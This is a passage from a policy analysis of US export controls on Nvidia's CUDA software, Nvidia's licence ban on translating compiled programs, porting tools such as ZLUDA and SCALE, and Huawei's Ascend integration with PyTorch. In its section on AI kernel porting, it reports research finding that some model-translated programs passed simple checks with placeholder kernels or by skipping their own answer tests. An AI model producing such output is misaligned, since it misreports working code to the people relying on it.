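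The omission looks deliberate. ECCN 4E001 covers know-how for using most controlled computers, but it expressly excludes know-how for using 4A090 machines and 4D090 software. Other entries do cover software for use. ECCN 3D002 controls software for using certain chip-making machines, and ECCNs 3D991 and 4D994 cover software for using less advanced chips and computers. These last two are subject only to anti-terrorism controls, which require a licence for a few countries such as North Korea but not for China. The control list can therefore include a driver written only for a modest chip but not one written only for a top-end AI chip.

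Because Nvidia also sells less powerful chips, CUDA might fall under 3D991 or 4D994, which would matter for exports to Huawei. Huawei's Entity List entry has a footnote that triggers a version of the foreign direct product rule. That version covers foreign-made direct products of software classified as 3D991 or 4D994, but not of EAR99 software. If CUDA were in either category, a program that a German engineer compiled with nvcc might need an American licence before it could go to Huawei.

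BIS could add the word "use" to 3D001 and 4D090, but the change would probably not cover CUDA. The EAR's definition of "use" joins its six activities with "and", and BIS has long read it as requiring all six. CUDA operates a GPU but does not overhaul or refurbish one. A drafter could avoid this problem by borrowing wording from 3D611, the entry for military-electronics software, which lists operation and maintenance as separate grounds for control.

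The phrase "specially designed" would still be an obstacle to restricting CUDA. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *"Specially Designed" Decision Tool* treats software for use in or with a listed item as specially designed, and this includes CUDA. But the EAR's definition then releases software that its maker knowingly developed both for controlled items and for items under anti-terrorism controls alone. Nvidia has developed CUDA for both gaming cards and data-centre GPUs since launching it in 2007, and it would have a strong claim to the release if its records from the time showed this.

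### Three ways to write a control

Suppose that BIS still wanted to keep CUDA from Chinese laboratories that train large AI models. It could define the software by name, by function or by user. Eight programs make a useful test:

- the CUDA Toolkit
- Nvidia's driver
- cuDNN
- LLVM's code generator for Nvidia GPUs, which produces PTX
- PyTorch
- TensorFlow
- AMD's ROCm
- TileLang, an open-source language for writing kernels that can target Nvidia, AMD and Huawei chips

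A good definition would cover the three closed Nvidia products and leave the open frameworks alone.

The shortest control would name the product, such as "the NVIDIA CUDA Toolkit, and any part of it". Its meaning would be clear when it took effect. But it would not cover the driver or cuDNN, which Nvidia distributes separately, so BIS would have to name those too and update the list as Nvidia renamed, split or merged its packages. It would also not cover AMD's ROCm, even though AMD's best chips exceed the same TPP threshold as Nvidia's.

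The words "any part of it" would make the restriction too broad. Nvidia lets developers distribute the CUDA runtime, cuBLAS, and libraries for image processing and random numbers, so video editors, medical-imaging programs and engineering simulators can include them. The standard PyTorch and TensorFlow packages for Nvidia GPUs also fetch Nvidia's libraries during installation. But if BIS left those words out, a laboratory could get cuBLAS by installing PyTorch, without downloading the toolkit.

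A control that defined the software by its function could build on the chip rules and cover, for example, "software for programming an integrated circuit with a TPP of 4,800 or more". It would need no product names and would treat Nvidia and AMD alike. But TPP describes the chip, and the same software programs chips above and below the threshold. Nvidia's RTX 4090, a gaming card from 2022, has a TPP of about 5,285, so the 2023 rule covers it. The RTX 4060, from the same family, has a TPP of about 970. A programmer compiles for both with the same nvcc setting, `sm_89`.

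The largest data-centre GPUs have their own compiler settings, such as `sm_90` for Nvidia's H100 and H200. BIS could in principle make Nvidia remove these settings from the toolkit it supplies to China. A user could get round this by compiling to PTX for an older GPU and letting the driver translate it for the newer one. The program would run, although it might be slower because it would not use the newer chip's features. A control on the compiler would therefore achieve little unless it also covered the driver.

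Nvidia itself has tried to separate the two markets by contract. In late 2017 it changed the licence for its gaming-card driver to forbid deployment in data centres, except for blockchain processing. The driver did not change, so the separation depended on what customers had agreed to do with it.

PyTorch, TensorFlow, LLVM and TileLang fit the functional description about as well as CUDA does. Only the exclusion for published software would exempt them, and it would also exempt most of ROCm. A rule written to treat all chip makers equally would therefore fall mainly on Nvidia, because Nvidia has kept its code closed. It would also give Nvidia a reason to publish more of it. If BIS removed the exclusion to prevent this, the definition would cover all eight programs. Companies unsure of their position might then restrict more than the law required. A commenter on the 2022 chip rule warned BIS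 that firms unable to follow its details would "over-comply" by stopping legitimate exports.

A functional control would also have to fit with BIS's licensing of the chips themselves. In January 2026 the Bureau of Industry and Security (2026) began reviewing licence applications case by case for exports to China of chips with a TPP below 21,000 and limited memory bandwidth. It gives Nvidia's H200, with a TPP of about 15,800, as an example. If the software threshold were a TPP of 4,800, BIS could approve the export of an H200 but leave the buyer without permission to receive its driver. The EAR already contain a licence exception for the minimum compiled software that a lawfully exported machine needs to operate. The driver would probably qualify. It is much less clear that cuDNN would, because an H200 works without it, although many AI programs run more slowly.

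A control by user would restrict supply to particular organisations, regardless of what the software does. An example is "any software subject to the EAR for programming a GPU, when the recipient is a listed developer of AI models". The Entity List is already a broader control of this kind. If CUDA is subject to the EAR, Nvidia needs a licence to supply it to Huawei or to other listed Chinese AI companies such as SenseTime and Zhipu, even if the toolkit is only EAR99. With a control by user, BIS would not have to write a technical definition, and the overlap between gaming cards and data-centre GPUs would not matter.

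It is hard to know who is using CUDA. Nvidia relies on the licence, in which users confirm that they are allowed to have the software. Under the 2020 edition, they confirmed that they were neither residents nor citizens of an embargoed country. The current edition covers only their location and whether US law bars them from receiving the software. A listed laboratory could ask an unlisted supplier to download the toolkit. The control would also cover harmless cases, such as an accountant at a listed company updating the graphics driver on a laptop.

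The table applies each definition to the eight programs, assuming that BIS keeps the exclusion for published software.

| Program | By name | By function | By user |
|---|---|---|---|
| CUDA Toolkit | Caught | Caught | Caught |
| Nvidia driver | Missed | Caught | Caught |
| cuDNN | Missed | Caught | Caught |
| LLVM's Nvidia code generator | Missed | Outside, as published | Outside, as published |
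| PyTorch | Public code missed; Nvidia toolkit libraries installed with it caught | Public code outside; Nvidia libraries installed with it caught | Public code outside; Nvidia libraries installed with it caught |
| TensorFlow | Same as PyTorch | Same as PyTorch | Same as PyTorch |
| ROCm | Missed | Mostly outside, as published | Mostly outside, as published |
| TileLang | Missed | Outside, as published | Outside, as published |
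| **Main mistakes** | Video editors, simulators and other programs that include Nvidia's libraries | CUDA and drivers for gaming cards and laptops | Ordinary graphics drivers at listed organisations |
| **Main gaps** | Driver, cuDNN, renamed products and AMD's software | Open tools that program the same chips | Unlisted laboratories and people who download for others |

### Copies, mirrors and updates

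A chip control can take effect before buyers have all the chips they want. When companies complained that the 2022 rule had taken effect too quickly, BIS answered that a six-month delay would have let Chinese buyers stockpile chip-making equipment and parts for supercomputers. But buyers can download CUDA in minutes, since the toolkit is a few gigabytes, and Chinese laboratories that use Nvidia GPUs already have it.

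Chinese universities and cloud companies also run mirrors, full public copies of popular software collections that give local users faster downloads. Several copy PyPI, the main public store of Python packages, where Nvidia posts cuBLAS and cuDNN. If Nvidia withdrew the packages, it would still have to persuade each mirror's operator to delete its copies. The toolkit needs no licence key and no connection to Nvidia's servers, so a computing cluster without internet access can keep using it indefinitely.

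Nvidia's contract gives it more power than its technology does. Nvidia may end the toolkit licence if it decides to stop providing the toolkit in a country, and users must then stop using the software and destroy every copy. On request, they must certify in writing that they have complied. Nvidia's 2025 driver licence is also revocable. In practice, Nvidia would have to find the users who ignored a termination and sue them in Santa Clara County, California, which the toolkit licence names as the place for disputes. Applications that developers had already distributed with Nvidia's libraries included would remain lawful under the licence.

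Withholding updates is more promising than recovering old copies. The effect on GPUs already in China would begin at zero and grow. Existing programs would run as before, but Chinese laboratories would lose new kernels, support for new model designs, and security fixes. If, after two years, a frozen library ran a laboratory's programs at 80% of the speed of the current one, the effect would be like losing a fifth of its GPUs. Skilled engineers can reduce that loss by writing their own kernels, and the Chinese laboratory DeepSeek has gone as far as moving its code to Huawei's chips.

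For GPUs that have not yet reached China, the driver matters much more. A new generation of GPUs needs a new driver, and outsiders cannot easily write one because recent Nvidia GPUs run only control software that Nvidia has digitally signed. If no one in China could get the new driver, smuggled GPUs of that generation would be useless there. But anyone who can smuggle servers into China can also smuggle in the driver, and the version Nvidia offers to customers in Singapore or Germany would work equally well in China. To prevent this, Nvidia would have to tie each driver to a registered machine, which would restrict the chip rather than the software.

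### The dispute over CUDA's spread

Neither BIS nor any member of Congress appears to have publicly proposed restricting CUDA itself. The dispute in Washington has been about chips, and CUDA comes up mainly as a reason to sell them.

Nvidia argues that its large base of CUDA developers is an American advantage. They create programs, libraries and courses that work best on Nvidia GPUs, and these attract more developers. If Chinese developers cannot buy Nvidia's chips, they will write for Huawei's instead and help find and fix faults in its software. The improved Huawei platform could then compete with Nvidia in other countries. Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, called the export controls a failure in May 2025 and said the company's share of the Chinese AI-chip market had fallen from 95% to 50% in four years. In July 2025 the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, made a similar case for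 selling China weaker Nvidia chips, saying the aim was to get its developers "addicted" to American technology.

BIS had already heard a version of this warning after the 2022 rule, when a member of Congress passed on a constituent's concern that foreign products, some of them Chinese, would fill the gap left by American companies. BIS replied that it shared the concern about unilateral controls and intended to keep them focused. It widened the controls on AI chips in 2023.

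Critics of Nvidia's argument answer that China's main shortage is computing power. A developer who knows CUDA still needs GPUs to train a large model. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, said in 2024 that the ban on advanced chips was the company's problem and that money never had been. Del Sozzo and colleagues put the performance gap created by the chip controls at up to 23.6 times, while a laboratory that lost a fifth of its speed to old libraries would face a gap of only 1.25 times. Selling China the chips to preserve CUDA's position would therefore give up the larger effect to protect the smaller one.

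They add that China would build its own platform in any case. Huawei announced its Ascend chips and CANN in October 2018, seven months before the US added the company to the Entity List. Chinese officials have pushed for domestic alternatives even when Nvidia's chips were available. In 2025 they discouraged companies from buying the H20, which Nvidia had designed to comply with US rules, and later told large technology companies to stop buying another Nvidia chip made for China.

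This evidence weakens Nvidia's case but does not refute it. Starting work on a rival platform is different from persuading developers to use it, and the controls clearly gave Chinese companies a stronger reason to try. The fall in Nvidia's market share is consistent with its account, but Nvidia would have lost share even if its customers still preferred CUDA, because it could not sell them its best chips. A better test would be how many Chinese developers stay with CUDA when they can choose freely between Nvidia's chips and Huawei's, but neither government has allowed that choice since 2022.

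If the United States never intends to withhold CUDA, Chinese reliance on it brings Nvidia revenue and slows the growth of Huawei's, but gives the government no way to stop a particular military project. Withholding CUDA would speed up the move to Huawei that Nvidia warns about, and existing copies would keep working. Both sides of the chip dispute therefore have reasons not to restrict CUDA. Nvidia wants the platform to spread, and supporters of strict chip controls can achieve more by restricting hardware.

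## Nvidia's licence clause against running CUDA programs on other chips

Nvidia restricts what people may do with programs they build with CUDA, though no government has restricted CUDA itself. Since 2021, Nvidia's online licence terms have forbidden users to convert compiled CUDA programs so that they run on another company's chips. Like an export control on software, this contract has to define what is forbidden, and someone has to detect violations.

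### What the clause covers

Nvidia's CUDA licence forbids users to reverse engineer, decompile or disassemble the output of its development tools "for the purpose of translating such output artifacts to target a non-NVIDIA platform". The November 2020 licence did not contain this clause. According to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia bans using translation layers for CUDA software* (2024), Nvidia added it to the online terms in 2021 and to the documentation included with CUDA 11.6 (released in January 2022) and later versions. The clause drew little attention until March 2024, when a software engineer called Longhorn pointed it out. It remains in Nvidia's current terms, dated January 2026.

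"Output" here means compiled programs, including the PTX and machine code that nvcc produces. Source code is not output, and developers keep all rights in their own applications under the licence. A laboratory can therefore rewrite its CUDA code for an AMD chip, or compile the same code with another company's compiler. Tom's Hardware concluded that recompiling was still "perfectly legal".

An older sentence makes that conclusion less certain. Both the 2020 licence and the current one let developers use the toolkit to build applications "only for use in systems with NVIDIA GPUs". A laboratory that wrote a program for its Nvidia GPUs and converted it for other chips years later seems to have complied with this term, but one that uses Nvidia's debugger on a program meant for AMD chips from the start probably has not.

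The newer clause is also ambiguous. PTX has a public specification, and Nvidia's driver routinely compiles it. Software that compiles the same PTX for an AMD chip translates it towards machine code, whereas a decompiler works back towards source code. The software's developer could therefore argue that none of the clause's three verbs applies. Nvidia could reply that "reverse engineer" is a broad term and that the clause's stated purpose describes this very act. No court appears to have ruled on the point. PTX that LLVM or Triton generates without Nvidia's compiler may not count as output of Nvidia's tools.

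### ZLUDA: translating the compiled program

The clause most closely fits ZLUDA, a translation layer that lets a program built for CUDA run on another company's chip. ZLUDA replaces Nvidia's driver library with one that has the same function names, so an unmodified program loads it instead. It compiles the PTX stored in the program for an AMD GPU and redirects calls for libraries such as cuBLAS to AMD's equivalents. It cannot handle a program that contains only finished machine code.

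Andrzej Janik started ZLUDA in 2020 for Intel's graphics chips while working at Intel. Intel considered the project but declined to fund it, as Larabel (2024) reported in *AMD Quietly Funded A Drop-In CUDA Implementation Built On ROCm*. AMD hired Janik as a contractor in 2022 to adapt ZLUDA to its GPUs, then stopped paying him in early 2024. Janik released the code as open source that February, as his contract allowed if AMD ended the work. He said at the time that the project was "now abandoned", according to Tom's Hardware's *Software allows CUDA code to run on AMD and Intel GPUs*.

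In August 2024 AMD asked Janik to take down the ZLUDA code it had paid for. An unnamed sponsor then funded a version aimed at AI programs, according to Tom's Hardware's *CUDA-beating ZLUDA breathes new life with financial backing from unknown party*. Tom's Hardware's *CUDA emulator for AMD GPUs Zluda loses funding with v6 release* reports that this funding has also ended, and that Janik now treats ZLUDA as a weekend project and works on whatever he finds most entertaining, such as physics effects in old games.

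The dates don't support blaming Nvidia's clause for these setbacks, since it was already online when AMD hired Janik. AMD itself demanded the removal of the code, and Nvidia does not appear to have sued anyone over ZLUDA. Larabel guessed that AMD might have withdrawn for legal reasons, in which case the clause could have helped deter it, but AMD gave no public explanation.

Where ZLUDA works, it can be fast. Larabel's site, Phoronix, found that the 3D program Blender ran slightly faster on an AMD GPU through ZLUDA than through Blender's own AMD code. In Janik's tests on a Radeon RX 6800 XT, ZLUDA's scores on the benchmark program Geekbench were, in the best cases, 128–175% of those from OpenCL, an older programming standard that works on many makers' chips.

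Those tests used consumer graphics cards, and the results on AI work are less impressive. Tom's Hardware's *Solo dev enables running CUDA on AMD hardware in Windows* describes a developer who used ZLUDA to train a small network of 2.2 million parameters on an AMD gaming card. The training ran at a median of about 13,300 steps per second, and the developer later got much higher speeds by rewriting the program without ZLUDA. ZLUDA's *FAQ* lists server-class GPUs, the kind large AI laboratories use, as unsupported.

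### HIP and MUSIFY: converting the source code

People who have a program's source code can avoid using its compiled output. AMD's HIP is a version of C++ whose functions closely match CUDA's. For example, `cudaMalloc`, which reserves memory on the GPU, becomes `hipMalloc`. AMD's HIPIFY tools make these substitutions automatically, either by searching the text or by parsing the program as a compiler would. A developer then fixes what the tools could not convert and compiles the result for AMD GPUs.

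The remaining code can take the most work to convert. Pavlidakis, Kitching and colleagues (2025) explain one reason in *Cross-Vendor GPU Programming*. Nvidia GPUs run threads in groups of 32, called warps, while some AMD GPUs use groups of 64. Code that passes data between the threads of a warp may therefore give wrong answers after a conversion that looks complete. HIP also does not accept handwritten PTX instructions inside CUDA code. Pavlidakis and colleagues work for Spectral Compute, which sells a competing product, but the differences between the chips are real.

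Moore Threads, a Chinese GPU maker, offers a conversion tool called MUSIFY for its MUSA platform. After the clause attracted attention in 2024, the company said that MUSA and MUSIFY were independent of CUDA and did not involve Nvidia's licence terms, according to Hsiao's *Nvidia restricts CUDA usage on third-party GPUs*. Biren, another Chinese GPU maker, made a similar statement about its own software. If MUSIFY converts only source code, Moore Threads is right that the translation clause does not apply to it. Tom's Hardware was unsure in 2024 whether the tool also did some translation.

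BIS put both companies on the Entity List in October 2023, so Nvidia probably needs a licence to send them the toolkit. But their customers already have CUDA source code, much of it public, and can convert it without dealing with Nvidia again.

### SCALE: a different compiler for the same code

Spectral Compute, a London company with about 30 employees, makes SCALE, a replacement for Nvidia's nvcc compiler. SCALE accepts the same commands as nvcc but produces machine code for AMD GPUs, so the source code stays in CUDA. According to Spectral Compute's *Unpacking SCALE* (2024), SCALE is not a translation layer, because it uses none of Nvidia's runtime libraries. The company built it in a "clean room", meaning its engineers worked without access to Nvidia's code.

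CUDA has no formal specification. Programmers write whatever Nvidia's compiler, nvcc, accepts, and other compilers reject some of it. Spectral Compute's SCALE therefore has a mode that imitates nvcc's behaviour. It also presents AMD GPUs to the program as Nvidia compiler targets, such as `sm_86` for AMD's `gfx1030` design, and can split AMD's groups of 64 threads into two groups of 32. Spectral Compute rewrote most of CUDA's runtime and driver functions, and SCALE redirects cuBLAS calls to AMD's library. By March 2025, SCALE covered 60% of CUDA's programming interface, enough to run 13 widely used software packages.

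Kitching (2025), in *SCALE Benchmark case study*, compared SCALE with AMD's HIP on GROMACS, a program that simulates molecules. On one AMD MI210 GPU, the CUDA version compiled with SCALE ran at broadly the same speed as the HIP version. SCALE was furthest ahead on calculations that the HIP version still ran on the CPU because nobody had yet written the GPU code. SCALE's developer has since published results approaching six times the speed of converted code, according to TechSpot's *A tiny London startup built a CUDA compiler*. These comparisons are between ways of programming an AMD GPU, so they don't show whether a customer would lose speed by leaving Nvidia.

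SCALE has so far served scientists better than AI developers. In July 2026 Spectral Compute was still planning support for PyTorch and working on libraries such as cuDNN. The company had joined Nvidia's Inception programme in June. Nvidia almost certainly knows what the company sells, so it seems to tolerate a compiler that reads CUDA source.

### How far the law supports the clause

The clause is a contract term, so Nvidia can enforce it only against people who accepted the licence. A company that installs the toolkit has accepted it, but an artist who buys a rendering program and runs it on an AMD card through ZLUDA may never have seen it. Nvidia requires developers who distribute its libraries to use terms consistent with its own, but this probably doesn't bind every customer to the translation ban.

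Copyright law raises a separate issue, because ZLUDA and SCALE both reproduce the names and arguments of CUDA's functions. The leading American case is *Google v. Oracle*. When Google built Android, it copied about 11,500 lines of declaring code from Java, a programming platform that Oracle later bought. Declaring code names each function and specifies its inputs and outputs. Google wrote its own code to carry out those functions.

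The Supreme Court ruled 6–2 for Google in April 2021. It assumed, without deciding, that copyright can protect such an interface, and held that Google's copying was fair use. The copied lines made up 0.4% of the Java code at issue and were closely tied to uncopyrightable ideas. Programmers had spent years learning them, and Google had used them to build something new for smartphones. The majority thought that enforcing Oracle's copyright would limit the creativity of later programmers.

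Like Java developers, CUDA developers have spent years learning an interface, and AMD or Spectral Compute can cite that in arguing fair use. Their argument is weaker on competition. In Google v. Oracle, the Court found that Android was not a market substitute for Java's desktop version, whereas an AMD GPU that runs CUDA programs competes directly with an Nvidia GPU. HIP renames CUDA's functions, which reduces the copyright risk somewhat but does not remove it, because the functions are still arranged as they are in CUDA.

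Google had not promised to avoid reverse engineering, so the ruling does not help someone who has. American courts often enforce such promises. In *Bowers v. Baystate* (2003), the Federal Circuit upheld a software licence's ban on reverse engineering, even though copyright law alone might have allowed the reverse engineering. Nvidia therefore has a better claim against a toolkit user who breaks the clause than against someone who copies the interface without having agreed to the licence.

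The European Union's 2009 Software Directive limits these contracts. It lets a lawful user decompile a program when this is indispensable to get the information needed to make an independently created program work with it. The information must not already be readily available, and the user may decompile only the parts needed for compatibility. Any contract term that removes this right is void.

This protection would help a company that studies compiled CUDA programs to learn how its own driver must behave. It fits ZLUDA's everyday operation less well, because the directive allows decompiling to obtain information, whereas ZLUDA translates whole kernels to run them. A user could instead rely on a separate provision that permits the translation needed to use a program for its intended purpose, but a contract may exclude that provision.

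A dispute between the American software company SAS and World Programming, a British firm, shows how much the place of a lawsuit matters. World Programming studied a licensed copy of SAS's product to write software that could run programs written in SAS's language. In 2012 the EU's Court of Justice held that copyright does not protect a program's functions or its programming language, and that a licence cannot stop a lawful user from observing how a program behaves. In North Carolina, SAS won a judgment of about $79 million for breach of the licence, fraud and unfair trade practices. In 2018 an English court refused to enforce that judgment, partly because of the EU's software directive.

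Nvidia's licence specifies Delaware law and Californian courts, which favours Nvidia, but a Californian judgment would be hard to collect from a chip maker whose staff and assets are in China. Nvidia may also end the licence of anyone who takes part in a lawsuit against it over the toolkit, so a company that depends on CUDA would risk losing its licence by challenging the clause in court.

### AI models that write and port kernels

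The clause dates from a time when translating a compiled program was much cheaper than rewriting its source code. *More with Less* (Shen, Xu and Zhang, 2026) cites an estimate that reworking scientific code by hand for a new platform costs more than $11 million per 100,000 lines. At that rate, a laboratory with 20,000 lines of its own CUDA kernels would pay more than $2.2 million to move them.

Language models have cut this cost quickly. In August 2025 AMD published GEAK, an AI agent that writes GPU kernels. According to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic says Claude Mythos slashed software work to onboard AMD GPUs*, GEAK solved 19 of 30 tasks that human experts had already solved, and its kernels averaged 0.92 times the speed of the experts' kernels. KernelBench, a harder benchmark, tests whether a model can replace a PyTorch program with a faster kernel that gives the same results. *Multi-turn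 RL with Structural and Performance Aware Rewards for CUDA Kernel Generation* (2026) reports that OpenAI's general-purpose model o4-mini produced correct kernels for 38% of the tasks, at 0.78 times the baseline speed. In the same comparison, Cuda Agent, a system trained for this work, reached 86% and 3.09 times the baseline speed.

Scores like these depend heavily on the test's set-up. In an experiment in *How Much of a Real Workload Can LLM-Generated GPU Kernels Actually Reach?* (2026), changing only the language a model had to answer in raised its first-attempt success rate from 0.0% in CUDA to 10.7% in Triton. Four-fifths of the CUDA failures were compile errors in the surrounding C++ code, so the model rarely got as far as the GPU part. The paper also confirmed 22 faster kernels from OpenAI's GPT-5.6, with a median speed-up of 1.235 times. Some of the gain came from doing less arithmetic.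 One kernel computed only the upper half of a matrix, where PyTorch computes all of it and discards the lower half.

Letting a model see its errors and try again greatly improves its translations of code. Shen and colleagues tested a system that compiles and runs each translation and sends any failures back to the model for up to nine repairs. They translated 30 programs among CUDA, OpenMP (a standard for parallel programs) and SYCL (a cross-vendor alternative to CUDA). In the hardest direction, from OpenMP to SYCL, at most 12.5% of the first drafts worked, but after repairs between 58% and 79% did, depending on the model. Across all directions, the three models averaged 79% to 95%.

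For those averages, a translation passed if the program finished normally without printing a failure message. A stricter review lowered the averages to 69–86%. Of 999 translations by this system and an older one, about 700 had passed the simple checks, and the review rejected 117 of those. The most common fault was a placeholder, such as a kernel that only filled its output with zeros, and in 25 cases the translated program had skipped its own test of the answer. Faults like these could reach a training run unnoticed.

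The three models were DeepSeek V4 Flash, GLM-5.2 and Kimi K2.7 Code. All come from Chinese companies that publish their models' weights, so the United States could not keep this method from a Chinese laboratory. The target chip may matter more. DeepSeek's model translated 93% of the CUDA programs into OpenMP but only 70% into SYCL, which has far less public code for models to learn from. If that pattern holds, translating CUDA programs for Huawei's newer platform will be harder than for AMD's.

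Whole programs are harder to translate than single kernels because code in different files has to fit together. In the tests in *Kaizen* (2026), models translated individual kernels with up to 72% correctness, but none of the full programs translated by one of them, a 13-billion-parameter model, compiled.

Much larger models have completed real ports. In November 2026 Anthropic told investors that its Claude Mythos Preview model had taken about three days to do the software work needed to run a Claude model on AMD's MI355X GPUs, and had ported or written almost all the kernels. Anthropic estimated that the same job would take six to 12 months with traditional engineering. The three days covered getting prompt processing, the stage in which a model reads its input before replying, to run "at a useful level of performance". Anthropic did not say how the speed compared with Nvidia's GPUs.

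That month an AMD team used AI agents to bring 50 popular models to the company's PC GPUs in around three days, according to Larabel's *AMD Leverages AI + HRX Loom In Experiment*. Agents have also worked on chips with no CUDA-like history. Utro.ru's *ИИ-агенты начали ослаблять программный барьер Nvidia вокруг платформы CUDA* (2026) reports a start-up founder's account of using them to build a CUDA-like layer for a D-Matrix accelerator in ten hours.

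ITPro's *AMD expands its software stack with Rocm.ai* (2026) describes ROCm.ai, which gives popular coding agents detailed knowledge of AMD's software and lets them write, time and adjust kernels. AMD's head of AI software said in April 2026 that Claude was already better than HIPIFY, AMD's tool for translating CUDA code.

### What cheaper porting does to a restriction

A restriction on CUDA hurts users mainly through the time and work needed to move off it. If the move takes three days instead of six months, the delay is about one-sixtieth as long. For the parts of a port that AI models handle well, this applies equally to Nvidia's licence and to export controls.

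Nvidia's translation clause does not apply when an AI model rewrites a laboratory's own CUDA source code, because the model never touches compiled output. AI laboratories usually have their source code, so the clause mostly governs commercial software, such as engineering simulators, whose users receive only the compiled program. Using a model to translate the compiled code directly would probably breach the clause, but the new kernels might contain little evidence of where they came from.

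Easier porting also weakens an argument for selling Nvidia chips to China. That argument depends on CUDA keeping developers on Nvidia chips, but developers who can port their code in days can switch once Huawei's chips are good enough.

Lock-in has not disappeared, however. Nvidia uses AI to write its own kernels, and its chief executive, Jensen Huang, argues that nobody knows the company's chips better. Rivals have to catch up with a library that is also improving faster. A ported kernel also has to be checked for silent errors on the chip it is meant for. The research firm SemiAnalysis found in July 2026 that AMD was short of GPUs for its own agents to test their code on. A Chinese laboratory moving to Huawei's chips would have to set some aside for testing, while US controls on chip-making equipment limit how many Huawei can supply.

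## Huawei's Ascend chips: connecting a rival stack to PyTorch

A laboratory that moves to Huawei's Ascend chips can keep using its PyTorch programs because Huawei has connected the chips to PyTorch through an extension point reserved for outside hardware. Huawei needed nobody's permission to do this. The US government has responded by warning people not to use the chips, but it has not tried to restrict the code that connects them to PyTorch.

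### The reserved slot and the adapter

PyTorch stores a tensor's dispatch keys as a set of 64 bits, which limits how many keys can exist. Chip makers used to build a prototype on one of three reserved keys and then apply for a permanent key, like CUDA's. According to PyTorch's *Facilitating New Backend Integration by PrivateUse1* (2023), this meant changing many PyTorch files for every new chip, and more chip makers were asking for keys than the design could accommodate. PyTorch's developers therefore began to recommend that chip makers stay on the first reserved key, PrivateUse1. PyTorch 2.1, released in 2023, made this more practical by improving support for the key in parts of the framework where it had been weak.

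Besides its kernels and the fallback to the ordinary processor, the chip maker supplies a random-number generator and code for switching between devices. One function call renames the key, so Ascend users type "npu" (for neural processing unit) instead of "privateuse1". Only one backend can use the key in a given program, but few people use two such kinds of chip at once.

Huawei's adapter is a Python package called torch_npu, released under a BSD licence like PyTorch's own. Huawei has to change little of PyTorch itself, as the installation steps in Ascend's *torch-npu 2.14.0* (2026) show. The user installs CANN and the chip's driver, then the standard CPU-only build of PyTorch from PyTorch's own server, and finally torch_npu. PyTorch has loaded the adapter automatically since the adapter's version 2.5.1. An Ascend customer therefore runs the same PyTorch build as someone with no AI chip,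 and that build contains no Nvidia software.

Each build of the adapter works with only one version of PyTorch, so Huawei has to follow every release. It has been getting faster. Its test version for PyTorch 2.10 came out in January 2026 and the stable one in May, more than three months later. For PyTorch 2.13 the gap was about two months, and Huawei released its adapter for 2.14 on the same day, 15 October. Its engineers develop the package on GitCode, a Chinese code-hosting site, so it would still be available if GitHub, an American company, removed its mirror.

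Huawei has also sought recognition from PyTorch, which does require the project's agreement. PyTorch's installation page has a section for "additional platforms". According to PyTorch's *Additional Platforms Integration Guide*, a chip maker that wants to be listed there needs stable and nightly builds, documentation, a support channel and active maintenance, and must submit its entry for review as a pull request (a proposed change to a public repository). Fred Li, who leads Huawei's open-source computing team, told the Linux Foundation in September 2026 that Ascend was the first platform to be added. Li also said Huawei had helped start PyTorch's working group on outside accelerators and now wants "native" development, release and distribution for Ascend. That would probably bring more Ascend code into repositories where PyTorch's maintainers, many of them employed by American companies,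 review the changes.

### From `torch.mm` to the cube core

When A and B are in an Ascend chip's memory, `torch.mm(A, B)` runs the same way as on an Nvidia GPU until PyTorch's dispatcher looks up the matrix multiplication under PrivateUse1. The dispatcher then calls a function in torch_npu instead of one that leads to cuBLAS.

This function prepares the matrix multiplication and leaves the arithmetic to CANN. It works out the size of the result from the rows of A and the columns of B, reserves memory for it on the chip, and checks how the two matrices are stored. Ascend chips multiply fastest when a matrix is stored in small square blocks, which Huawei calls the NZ layout. If B is in that layout, the function calls a CANN operation named `aclnnMatmulWeightNz`; otherwise it calls `aclnnMm`. torch_npu finds these operations by name in CANN's compiled library while the program is running. CANN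 calculates how much working memory the job needs, then puts the kernel in the chip's queue.

Huawei's engineers write such kernels in Ascend C, a version of C++ for Ascend chips. In Huawei's *Matmul Instructions*, the programmer creates a matrix-multiplication object, initialises it, gives it the two matrices and any bias (numbers to add to the result), runs the multiplication and closes the object. The kernel runs on the chip's AI Cores, each of which has one "cube" core that multiplies blocks of numbers and two "vector" cores that handle element-by-element work such as additions.

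PTO ISA's *Matrix And Matrix-Vector Instruction Set*, public documentation for programming Ascend chips at a low level, includes a formula for how long a multiplication takes on the two generations before the Ascend 950. For an M×K matrix times a K×N matrix of 16-bit numbers, it is:

cycles = 14 + ⌈M/16⌉ × ⌈K/16⌉ × ⌈N/16⌉

The brackets mean rounding up to a whole number, and the 14 cycles are startup time. Multiplying a 40×50 matrix by a 50×60 one takes 14 + 3 × 4 × 4 = 62 cycles. Multiplying a 48×64 matrix by a 64×64 one also takes 62 cycles, although it involves 64% more multiplications, because the sides are multiples of 16. In each cycle the cube core can do 16 × 16 × 16 = 4,096 multiply-accumulates on 16-bit numbers, compared with 256 for a Tensor Core in Nvidia's A100. An Ascend chip has far fewer of these units than the A100 has Tensor Cores, so a kernel that splits its matrices into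 the wrong sizes wastes much of the chip's capacity.

The same difference also causes problems for portable languages such as Triton. A Triton program divides its work into tasks and spreads them over the chip's cores. Triton-Ascend's *Triton算子开发指南*, a guide to writing Triton kernels for Ascend, explains that GPUs have tens to hundreds of cores, while Ascend chips have only a few dozen. Huawei's software accepts up to 65,535 tasks at once, but if there are more tasks than physical cores, it runs them in several rounds, each of which adds start-up time. The guide recommends launching exactly as many tasks as there are cores and dividing the data more finely within each task. A Triton kernel written for GPUs may therefore run unchanged on an Ascend chip but need restructuring to run well.

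### How Huawei opened CANN

Until 2025, most of CANN was closed. On 5 August that year, Huawei announced that it would open the software. Eric Xu, one of Huawei's rotating chairmen, explained the decision in September in *Groundbreaking SuperPoD Interconnect* (2025). Customers had raised many problems with Ascend after the release of DeepSeek's open models, and Huawei had decided to make its money in AI from hardware. It therefore had little to gain from keeping CANN secret.

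Xu promised that Huawei would publish the source code of most of CANN by the end of 2025, but would open only the interfaces for the compiler and the virtual instruction set, much as Nvidia does with PTX and its translator.

Later that week Huawei set up a technical steering committee for CANN. According to Huawei's *Ascend* (2025), the company planned to release all of CANN's operators by the end of September, and the Ascend C language, the graph engine and other core components in December. Huawei also promised outside developers 1,500 petaflops of computing power and 30,000 development boards a year. In February 2026 GMT8 Press' *The ascend CANN completes open source and open access* (2026) reported that Huawei had finished open-sourcing CANN.

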